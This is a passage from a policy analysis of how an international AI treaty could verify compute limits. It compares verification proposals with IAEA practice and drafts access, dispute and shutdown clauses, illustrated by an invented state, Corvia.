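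If the Council is deadlocked, the draft still lets a party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and think an explicit threat would deter cheating. Their legal basis is self-defence, which they stretch to cover an AI system nobody has built yet. That argument is as weak as it was for the attacks on Iran, and a treaty cannot strengthen it, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements.

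The threat could also discourage honest declarations. Iran has objected that reporting its uranium would give its enemies a list of targets. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it received, including the location of every declared group of chips, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips together is that other parties could disable them more easily. A state that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips, and it would remain open to attack afterwards.

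### Proposals that leave the legal question open

Most other work concentrates on technical methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking what states declare and looking for what they do not. Their paper covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification:

- security features built into chips
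- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Only intelligence work, in their assessment, may be feasible without the other state's cooperation.

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume the refusal hides a substantive one. Making refusal a breach is sound, and in 1993 it allowed the IAEA's Board to find North Korea in non-compliance without proof of a hidden stock. Presuming a hidden violation is more dangerous, because a state may obstruct inspectors without having one. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, but nobody found the stockpiles this had seemed to confirm after the 2003 invasion.

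*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to locate chips, how to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and how to test another country's models. International inspectors would visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. The paper assumes "substantial political will", so it takes as given that states have agreed to let inspectors in.

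*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, deals more directly with who should inspect. It came out of the two-day analysis of the university's arms control database in April 2026, and it recommends a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. The inspectorate would mainly monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked abnormal. Some abnormal readings would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another.

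An automatic trigger would address a real weakness, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it would need to be very accurate. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training correctly 95% of the time, in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, a network watching 1,000 of them would trigger 50 needless inspections. Governments would soon want a way to cancel some, which would restore the political decision the trigger was meant to avoid. A trigger also determines only when inspectors set out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the terms of access for later work, so a state could still dispute what it had agreed to when inspectors arrived.

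Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check each country's regulation of AI and later try out data centre inspections. Countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips, which gives states a reason to consent. Nuclear suppliers have long obtained item-specific safeguards agreements in the same way, by making them a condition of supply. This method works on countries that need to import chips, but it puts much less pressure on the United States, or on China as its own chip industry grows.

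*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve international search warrants. A judge would be more independent than a council of governments. But the host could keep the post empty by rejecting every candidate, unless the treaty let someone else make the appointment, as the IAEA's model agreement does for arbitrators. The host would also need a law requiring its police and courts to honour the warrant.

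*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring violations to a multilateral body modelled on the IAEA's Board. One possible penalty is losing access to shared computing power. That would be a stronger sanction than the IAEA's power to withdraw technical assistance, at least against a country that relied on the shared computers.

| Proposal | What states would declare | Who could enter, and on what ground | Who would settle disputes |
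|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Groups of more than 16 H100s, chip transfers, training runs above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors at declared sites at all times; elsewhere if the United States and China both agree | The Executive Council, with no tribunal |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code used in large-scale computing | Depends on a future agreement | Left to that agreement |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, their location and what they are used for | International inspectors, once states agree | Left to that agreement |
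| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Data on power, chip exports and cloud use | A new inspectorate, on a routine visit, a state's request or an automatic alarm; terms of access unsettled | Unsettled |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, so researchers largely agree that inspectors need to visit data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

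### Which IAEA tools could transfer

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. The tools cover three kinds of information: what the state provides, what the agency collects itself, and other material such as news reports. Krawec looks for a counterpart to each tool in AI model development and in computing hardware, then assesses how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to run it, and how soon it could start.

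Krawec describes three tools in detail. One is a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments, which Krawec rates highly. It would copy the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which automatically gathers such material twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

Voluntary reporting rates medium. States already tell the IAEA more than they are required to, for example about trade in uranium concentrate. AI companies have published "system cards" on the abilities and risks of their models since 2019. Krawec suggests adding incident reports and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, though companies would still choose what to disclose.

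A hardware inventory rates low because no international body has the power to demand one. The IAEA requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at each plant, and a data centre could produce a similar list of its chips, servers and networking equipment. Many operators presumably keep one already.

The three ratings follow how much consent each tool needs more closely than how technically difficult it is. They are one researcher's judgements about present conditions, and a treaty that created an inspectorate would immediately raise the inventory's rating. Without such a treaty, the tools that can start soonest provide leads rather than proof. A database might show that a company had bought 5,000 chips, but someone would still have to enter the building to count them.

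### Where the comparison with nuclear material holds

Chips and nuclear material are both physical, and a state needs a lot of either to do something dangerous. Few companies make advanced chips, and Belfield notes that many production steps involve only one to three. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, and each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. An inspectorate could therefore follow new chips from the factory.

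Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate items with serial numbers. A count of 10,000 chips should be exact, while measurements of uranium gas always have a margin of error. Unlike hidden uranium, a hidden stock of chips also loses value within a few years as better chips appear.

Chips differ from nuclear material in the traces they leave. Inspectors found uranium particles in Syria in 2024, 17 years after Israel bombed the reactor there. An emptied data hall may still have unusually large power and cooling systems, but samples wiped from its floor will not show what the chips did. Delaying an inspection is therefore more harmful for chips than for nuclear material, especially when there are few enough chips to move in a van.

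The use of a chip can also change in moments. The two-hour rule at centrifuge plants works because operators need more than two hours to restore altered pipes. A data centre's operator can stop a banned training run with a command, and the chips will look the same when inspectors walk in. Surprise visits are therefore not enough without a record of what the chips do between visits. The nearest equivalent to highly enriched uranium is the finished model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are a file that can be copied and taken away.

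It may also be harder to establish what counts as a violation. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent way of detecting a harmful system in advance. This matters a great deal for a rule against "dangerous" models but less for a limit on FLOP or the number of chips, which is one reason so many proposals use such limits.

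Companies own most data centres, and a single building may serve thousands of customers in many countries. The host state is still responsible for giving inspectors access, but an inspection could expose a foreign hospital's records or another government's files, which the host state may have promised to protect. Inspections of nuclear plants rarely create this problem, because a plant's secrets mostly belong to its operator and the state.

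### Can inspectors make up for immature technology?

The devices that would reduce the need for visits are not ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as meters inside chips that count operations, were the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

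Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often fill the gap. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure declared chips do not leave. They could also limit the cables between groups of chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If inspectors allowed fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups, the data centre could serve customers efficiently but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

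This argument is convincing for anything an inspector can see, including the number of chips, the wiring and whether the power is off. It is weaker for what a running chip is computing. To check that, inspectors would need the company's records and a way to rerun part of the work on computers that both sides trust. Such computers do not yet exist. Physical access could therefore support a freeze or a cap on chips fairly soon, but rules that make fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden work would take longer.

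Inspectors also need to learn that a site exists before a right to inspect it can help, as with Syria's hidden uranium. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular facilities, though it can name the owners of most of the rest. They report that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, which is 625 times the size at which the draft treaty requires a declaration. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater data centres as a possible hiding place, though it remains unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale that leading models require.

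Sovereignty is the most obvious objection. American and Chinese inspectors would be stationed in each other's data centres, and larger training runs anywhere in the world would need their approval. States have accepted resident inspectors before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But those inspectors watched the gates and had no say over what the factories made.

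The risk of espionage is greater than at a nuclear plant, because copied model weights are a finished product, while a stolen centrifuge design still has to be built. The fear is reasonable, since American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq for spying. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that both sides have vetted and that reveal only whether the operator has kept to the rules. The draft treaty's lighter checks at sensitive sites would also protect secrets, but a state that planned to cheat would probably do so at a military data centre. Lighter access there is safe only if the automated methods work, and those methods are not ready.

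Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that shows signs of tampering rather than equipment that is impossible to break. The IAEA's seals work on this principle. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions and obliges the state to explain, though the seal does not stop a theft.

Recruiting inspectors is another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector might therefore hope for a job at the company under inspection.

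The pace of change may be the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ to stop the same models. The limit on undeclared chips would have to drop from 16 to about two, and inspectors could not search for pairs of chips. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, but inspectors would find research much harder to check than a building.

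The draft's focus on training is also becoming outdated. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could leave most everyday use alone. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. If models can do AI research, inspectors will also have to know what finished models are working on, which brings them much closer to companies' and customers' secrets.

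To keep the limits current, the draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The IAEA's Board can also amend the Additional Protocol's equipment lists, though more slowly, but those lists are a narrow technical matter. Changing the permitted size of a training run, or the number of chips a company may keep undeclared, would change the main terms of the agreement, and every state outside the Council would have agreed in advance to accept such changes without voting on them.

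## Drafting access and dispute clauses for AI compute

Most AI proposals leave the terms of access to later negotiation. Whoever drafts them will face eleven choices, and earlier inspection disputes are relevant to all of them. Recommendations without a named source are inferences from those disputes, not published proposals.

### Which sites and uses to cover

A drafter can define coverage by the number of chips, the size of a training run or the kind of work the chips do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats chips as one group if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. An owner who spreads chips over several buildings still has to connect them to train one model, so a drafter should keep the third test even if the numbers change.

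A looser agreement could require states only to declare large runs in advance. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept this while still competing, because each would face fewer surprises. The agreement would still need access clauses, since inspectors would have to look for undeclared runs.

The IAEA could not routinely inspect Iran's centrifuge workshops because they held no nuclear material. Stores of spare chips, server assembly plants and the network equipment that could connect small groups of chips could escape inspection in the same way. The agreement should list them from the start, even if inspectors rarely check them.

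Such a long list may put governments off. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system whose powers can grow quickly. But Russia's objections to the IAEA's state-level concept suggest that governments resist powers that seem to grow without their consent. The text could therefore set out the later stages in advance, along with the vote that would start each one.

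### Reaching undeclared sites

The Additional Protocol is a better model for AI compute access clauses than the special inspection that North Korea blocked, because it requires states to grant access once inspectors have an unresolved question.

For chips, that question will often arise from sales records. Researchers have not matched 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of these to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors should be able to give a state a list of serial numbers and ask where the chips are. An inadequate answer would be grounds for access.

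Some checks need no site visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes random return requests, in which an owner must send back a particular chip at short notice, and a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. Both methods are meant for enforcing American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could also serve an international agreement.

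The most likely objection is that a low threshold for access would encourage inspectors to search without specific grounds. Requiring them to ask for an explanation and try remote checks first would address much of this concern. Inspectors should be able to skip those steps if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, as the Additional Protocol allows.

### What counts as evidence

North Korea and Iran both objected to evidence from foreign intelligence. An agreement could exclude such evidence, accept it for all purposes, or accept it only as a reason to inspect. The last option is the safest because inspectors can check the intelligence before anyone relies on it for a finding.

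The same caution applies to instruments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal undeclared work. The check compares each period of activity with a reference record of declared work. When the record omitted one permitted kind of work, the check flagged all work of that kind. With a complete record, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while other work, including a hidden run alongside declared work, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A score of 0.67 could therefore come from declared work or from other work. Such a score is enough to justify asking a question or requesting a visit, but it is a poor basis for declaring a breach.

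Physical evidence can mislead too. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved dummy servers with real-looking serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The clause should therefore let inspectors count the machines, examine their labels and check that they work. Inspectors also need an earlier inventory to compare with what they find.

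### Who may start or block an inspection

Inspectors could choose sites themselves, as they did in Iraq. Alternatively, any party could demand an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, though no party to that convention has used the right. The draft AI treaty instead gives the United States and China a veto each.

An AI agreement should let the inspectorate's own staff open an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. Other parties could also request one. A board could stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, with the accused state excluded.

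The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, may refuse to join on those terms. The IAEA offers a partial solution. It guarantees 13 of its Board's 35 seats to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), which gives them lasting influence but no veto. If the United States and China still insisted on a veto, the agreement could at least require them to use it openly, give reasons within 12 hours and accept temporary restrictions on the chips concerned.

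### Protecting secrets

Brazil and the IAEA settled their dispute at Resende by letting inspectors see the pipes but not the centrifuges. Data centre inspections similarly need to separate proof of compliance from all other information. Daley calls this "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

One option is a secure processor beside each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that issue verifiable "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how. If an inspector had a question about a receipt, they could examine the data in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they could remember.

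Daley doubts that technology alone can solve the problem. Even summary data may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a future AI system may learn more from stored data than anyone can today. States that fear this withhold information, so the other side has more doubts and demands more access.

Deleting data early would reduce the risk of spying but could destroy evidence. A compromise is to leave the full records with the operator and give the inspectorate only their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the records. The inspectorate could later check that the operator had kept the originals intact.

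### Military exemptions

The agreement could allow no military exemption, exempt whole military sites from inspection, or keep military work secret while still letting inspectors count the chips. The long dispute over nuclear submarine fuel shows the danger of letting nuclear material go uninspected for years. Under the third option, inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving a military site without learning what the chips compute.

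Counting chips is not enough if the exempt site is large. At the chip speed in the worked case below, 100 chips would need about 289 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 10,000 would need less than three. A small, isolated group of exempt chips is therefore tolerable, but a large one is not. The agreement should also cap the total number of chips across all exempt sites, because a state could otherwise create 100 small ones.

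Armed forces will object that they need more chips than any safe cap allows. They may well be right, and no wording removes the conflict. For chips above the cap, a state would have to accept monitoring devices that both sides trust or keep the chips switched off.

### Getting through the operator's door

Companies own most data centres, so the treaty also has to work in domestic courts. It is better to require the state, before the agreement takes effect, to pass a law allowing inspectors to enter than to let it promise access and leave the details to its own law. American law on chemical inspections lets owners refuse entry until the government gets a warrant, and a 24-hour deadline leaves little time to get one.

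Governments can also get an owner's consent before they need it. The United States already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year as a condition of receiving chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The same kind of licence could include an inspection clause, and cloud companies could put a matching clause in their customers' contracts.

Licences would not cover chips that owners already have, and courts might not let a government require a business to give up a constitutional right. The entry law would therefore still need a fast warrant procedure, with a judge on call.

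### Keeping technical rules up to date

Iran's return to the old version of Code 3.1 shows why the agreement should state that its technical annexes bind the parties, that no party can change them alone, and that an old version does not come back into force if a party rejects the new one. Deciding who may change the numbers in the annexes is harder, because formal treaty amendment is too slow and an official with unlimited discretion could change the substance of the agreement.

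Deadlines, like thresholds, can go out of date. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. If the trailing country cheats, the leader has to detect it and resume work before the cheater catches up. In the model, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins two years later, because a later cheater starts with more computing power. A rule that allowed ten months for detection and response would work at first but be too slow a year later.

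Gan also estimates when monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheater in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32, so roughly a one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, countries have to pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance. Monitoring would stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the response took two months.

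These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive. The general conclusion that a fixed deadline protects less as computing power grows is more reliable than the dates. One solution is to give every threshold and deadline an expiry date, after which a stricter value applies unless the parties renew the old one. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, but they would know the stricter value in advance.

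### Who interprets the text

The IAEA and its critics have argued for decades about whether inspectors may ask if a declaration is complete, and nobody has taken the question to arbitration. An AI agreement would soon raise similar questions.

Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose another run needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP without repetition and 1.2 × 10²⁴ with it. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban that run only if repeated calculations counted toward the total.

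A standing panel of lawyers and engineers would be better at deciding such questions than the inspectorate, which would be judging its own powers, or a political board, which might decide according to who owned the data centre. The panel would be especially useful if any party could ask it what a clause meant without accusing anyone. Its answers should bind all the parties, which an IAEA arbitration does not do.

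Daley proposes a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical assessments, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. Daley also warns that governments, not engineers, ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The panel should therefore interpret the limits and leave governments to set them.

### Duties while a dispute is pending

An illustrative case shows how little time there may be. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about the speed of an H100, and training uses 40% of that capacity. In a day, 1,000 chips perform:

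1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP

They reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes about 2.9 days.

| Delay before inspectors get in | Work done by 1,000 chips | Work done by 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours' notice | 3.5% of the limit | 35% of the limit |
| Five-day challenge procedure | 17% of the limit | 1.7 times the limit |
| 90-day dispute | 3.1 times the limit | 31 times the limit |

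After 90 days, the larger group could have done more computing than it took to train GPT-4. The table's figures also favor the inspectors, because they are for a run that starts when the notice arrives. A run on 10,000 chips that was already 70% complete would finish within the 24 hours. Scher and colleagues assume less precise but faster arithmetic and 50% use of capacity. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days, and 10,000 chips would need little more than one day.

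A rule that the state must keep performing its duties during a dispute is therefore necessary but too weak. The dispute is about whether the state must admit inspectors, so the state will say it has no such duty to perform. The agreement also needs separate temporary duties that apply during the dispute, whichever side turns out to be right.

The mildest option is to preserve records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes copying a chip's memory at random moments and storing hashes of the copies securely in the hardware. In an audit, the developer would have to produce matching copies, and the code and data that explain how each led to the next. The logs could stay on site, like an aircraft's "black box", unless an incident made it necessary to open them. They would also cover the time between visits, since physical inspection, as Ansari notes, cannot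 provide continuous monitoring.

If the records survive, a panel can still establish after 90 days what the chips did on the first day. But in that time the operator could finish a banned model and copy it, in which case detection provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Records are therefore enough for a dispute about past work or a small group of chips, but not for one about 10,000 chips that may be in the middle of a run.

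Inspectors could also ask the operator to slow the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training but not everyday use. This is probably the best temporary measure where inspectors can check the cables.

Switching the chips off is more certain. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. With the chips off, the model gets no further training during a 90-day dispute, and the pressure to settle quickly shifts to the operator.

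That pressure is unfair if the operator has done nothing wrong. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 chips cost some $310 million. If they stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $214,000 of their value, so a wrongful shutdown would waste about $1.1 million in five days and $19 million in 90. These figures leave out lost sales, staff, buildings and claims from customers, which could easily cost more than the chips' lost time. Turning off a whole site could also stop computing unrelated to AI.

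The shutdown article in Scher and colleagues' draft provides no compensation. An agreement should compensate operators who cooperated and turned out to be innocent, and set a short deadline for the ruling to limit the amount owed. It also has to prevent abuse of the shutdown mechanism. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions when the same device both verifies and enforces. Requiring joint approval protects operators from a hostile government but takes time. The agreement could make record-keeping automatic, let the inspectorate order slower connections, and leave shutdowns to a panel that must decide within hours.

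### Attack, suspension and withdrawal

Iran has used the attacks on its nuclear sites to justify refusing inspections and withholding reports. An AI agreement should treat the two separately. After an attack, inspectors could stay away while a site was dangerous, but the state would still have to report on its surviving chips within, say, ten days. Because a copy of the report might serve as a target list, the state could show it to a few inspectors in a third country without letting them keep a copy.

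The agreement should also say whether a party may suspend it. New START did not say, but Russia suspended it anyway. A narrow clause could let a state postpone a visit to a named site for seven days at a time, provided it states the danger there and keeps the site's chips switched off during the delay. A state might still exaggerate the danger, but it would gain no computing time.

A promise not to attack declared sites, like the one between India and Pakistan, would make honest declarations safer. The draft treaty permits strikes instead, and its defenders can fairly argue that such a promise might protect a state that had decided to cheat. The promise could therefore exclude sites that a state failed to declare.

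North Korea left the NPT with its nuclear plants intact. Besides making a departing state give up its large groups of chips, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would disable the chips unless several parties regularly approved their use. These locks would not depend on the goodwill of a state that had decided to leave. But they would also give foreigners power over the state's hospitals, banks and armed forces, which is a strong reason for a state to refuse them.

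### One refusal under two clauses

Corvia, an invented state, has 10,000 chips in one hall of a declared data centre. On 1 March, the hall's power readings stop matching its declared workload. Inspectors request access with 24 hours' notice, and Corvia refuses on 2 March. It says the operator forgot to declare a permitted workload, and that the hall also handles military intelligence.

The first draft clause leaves the matter to governments:

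> If a state refuses access, the Director-General shall report the refusal to the Board. The Board may, by a majority of its members, call on the state to give access without delay.

The IAEA's Board is obviously too slow. It took 16 days after the agency's formal request to call North Korea's case urgent, and in that time Corvia's chips could do 5.5 times the permitted computing. The Board's members also have no good way to judge a power reading, so they may vote according to their relations with Corvia. If they do call for access, however, the call carries political weight, and they can follow it with sanctions.

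The second clause gives the decision to experts:

> If a state refuses access, a standing panel of three experts shall decide within 72 hours whether the request met the conditions of this agreement. The panel's decision is binding.

This is much faster but still too slow, because the ruling comes after four days, including the day's notice, and a run that began on 1 March would need only 2.9 days. The panel may also lack evidence, because the power reading is ambiguous and Corvia will not show outsiders its intelligence work. The panel can still rule on the request if the test is whether inspectors had an unresolved question. If the clause required it to decide whether a banned run had taken place, it would probably have to guess.

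Corvia could also delay the panel by objecting to its members. The parties should therefore appoint the members before any dispute and have an outside official fill vacancies. The panel's three experts would still be unable to enforce their ruling if Corvia ignored it.

A better clause would shut down the chips first and then involve both the panel and the Board. If Corvia refused access, it would have to preserve its records and switch off the hall within six hours. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown from outside by checking a power meter, provided they had sealed it beforehand and made sure that the hall had no other supply. Requiring slower connections instead would not work, because inspectors cannot check the cables from outside a closed hall. The panel would confirm or lift the shutdown within 72 hours, and the Board would decide what to do if Corvia disobeyed.

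If Corvia was telling the truth, three days without the chips would waste about $640,000 of their value, plus any business the operator lost, and the inspectorate would owe compensation. If Corvia kept the power on, the meter would show a separate breach within hours, so the Board would not have to decide what the chips had been computing. Corvia might still accept the penalty and finish its model, and neither the panel nor the Board could physically stop it.
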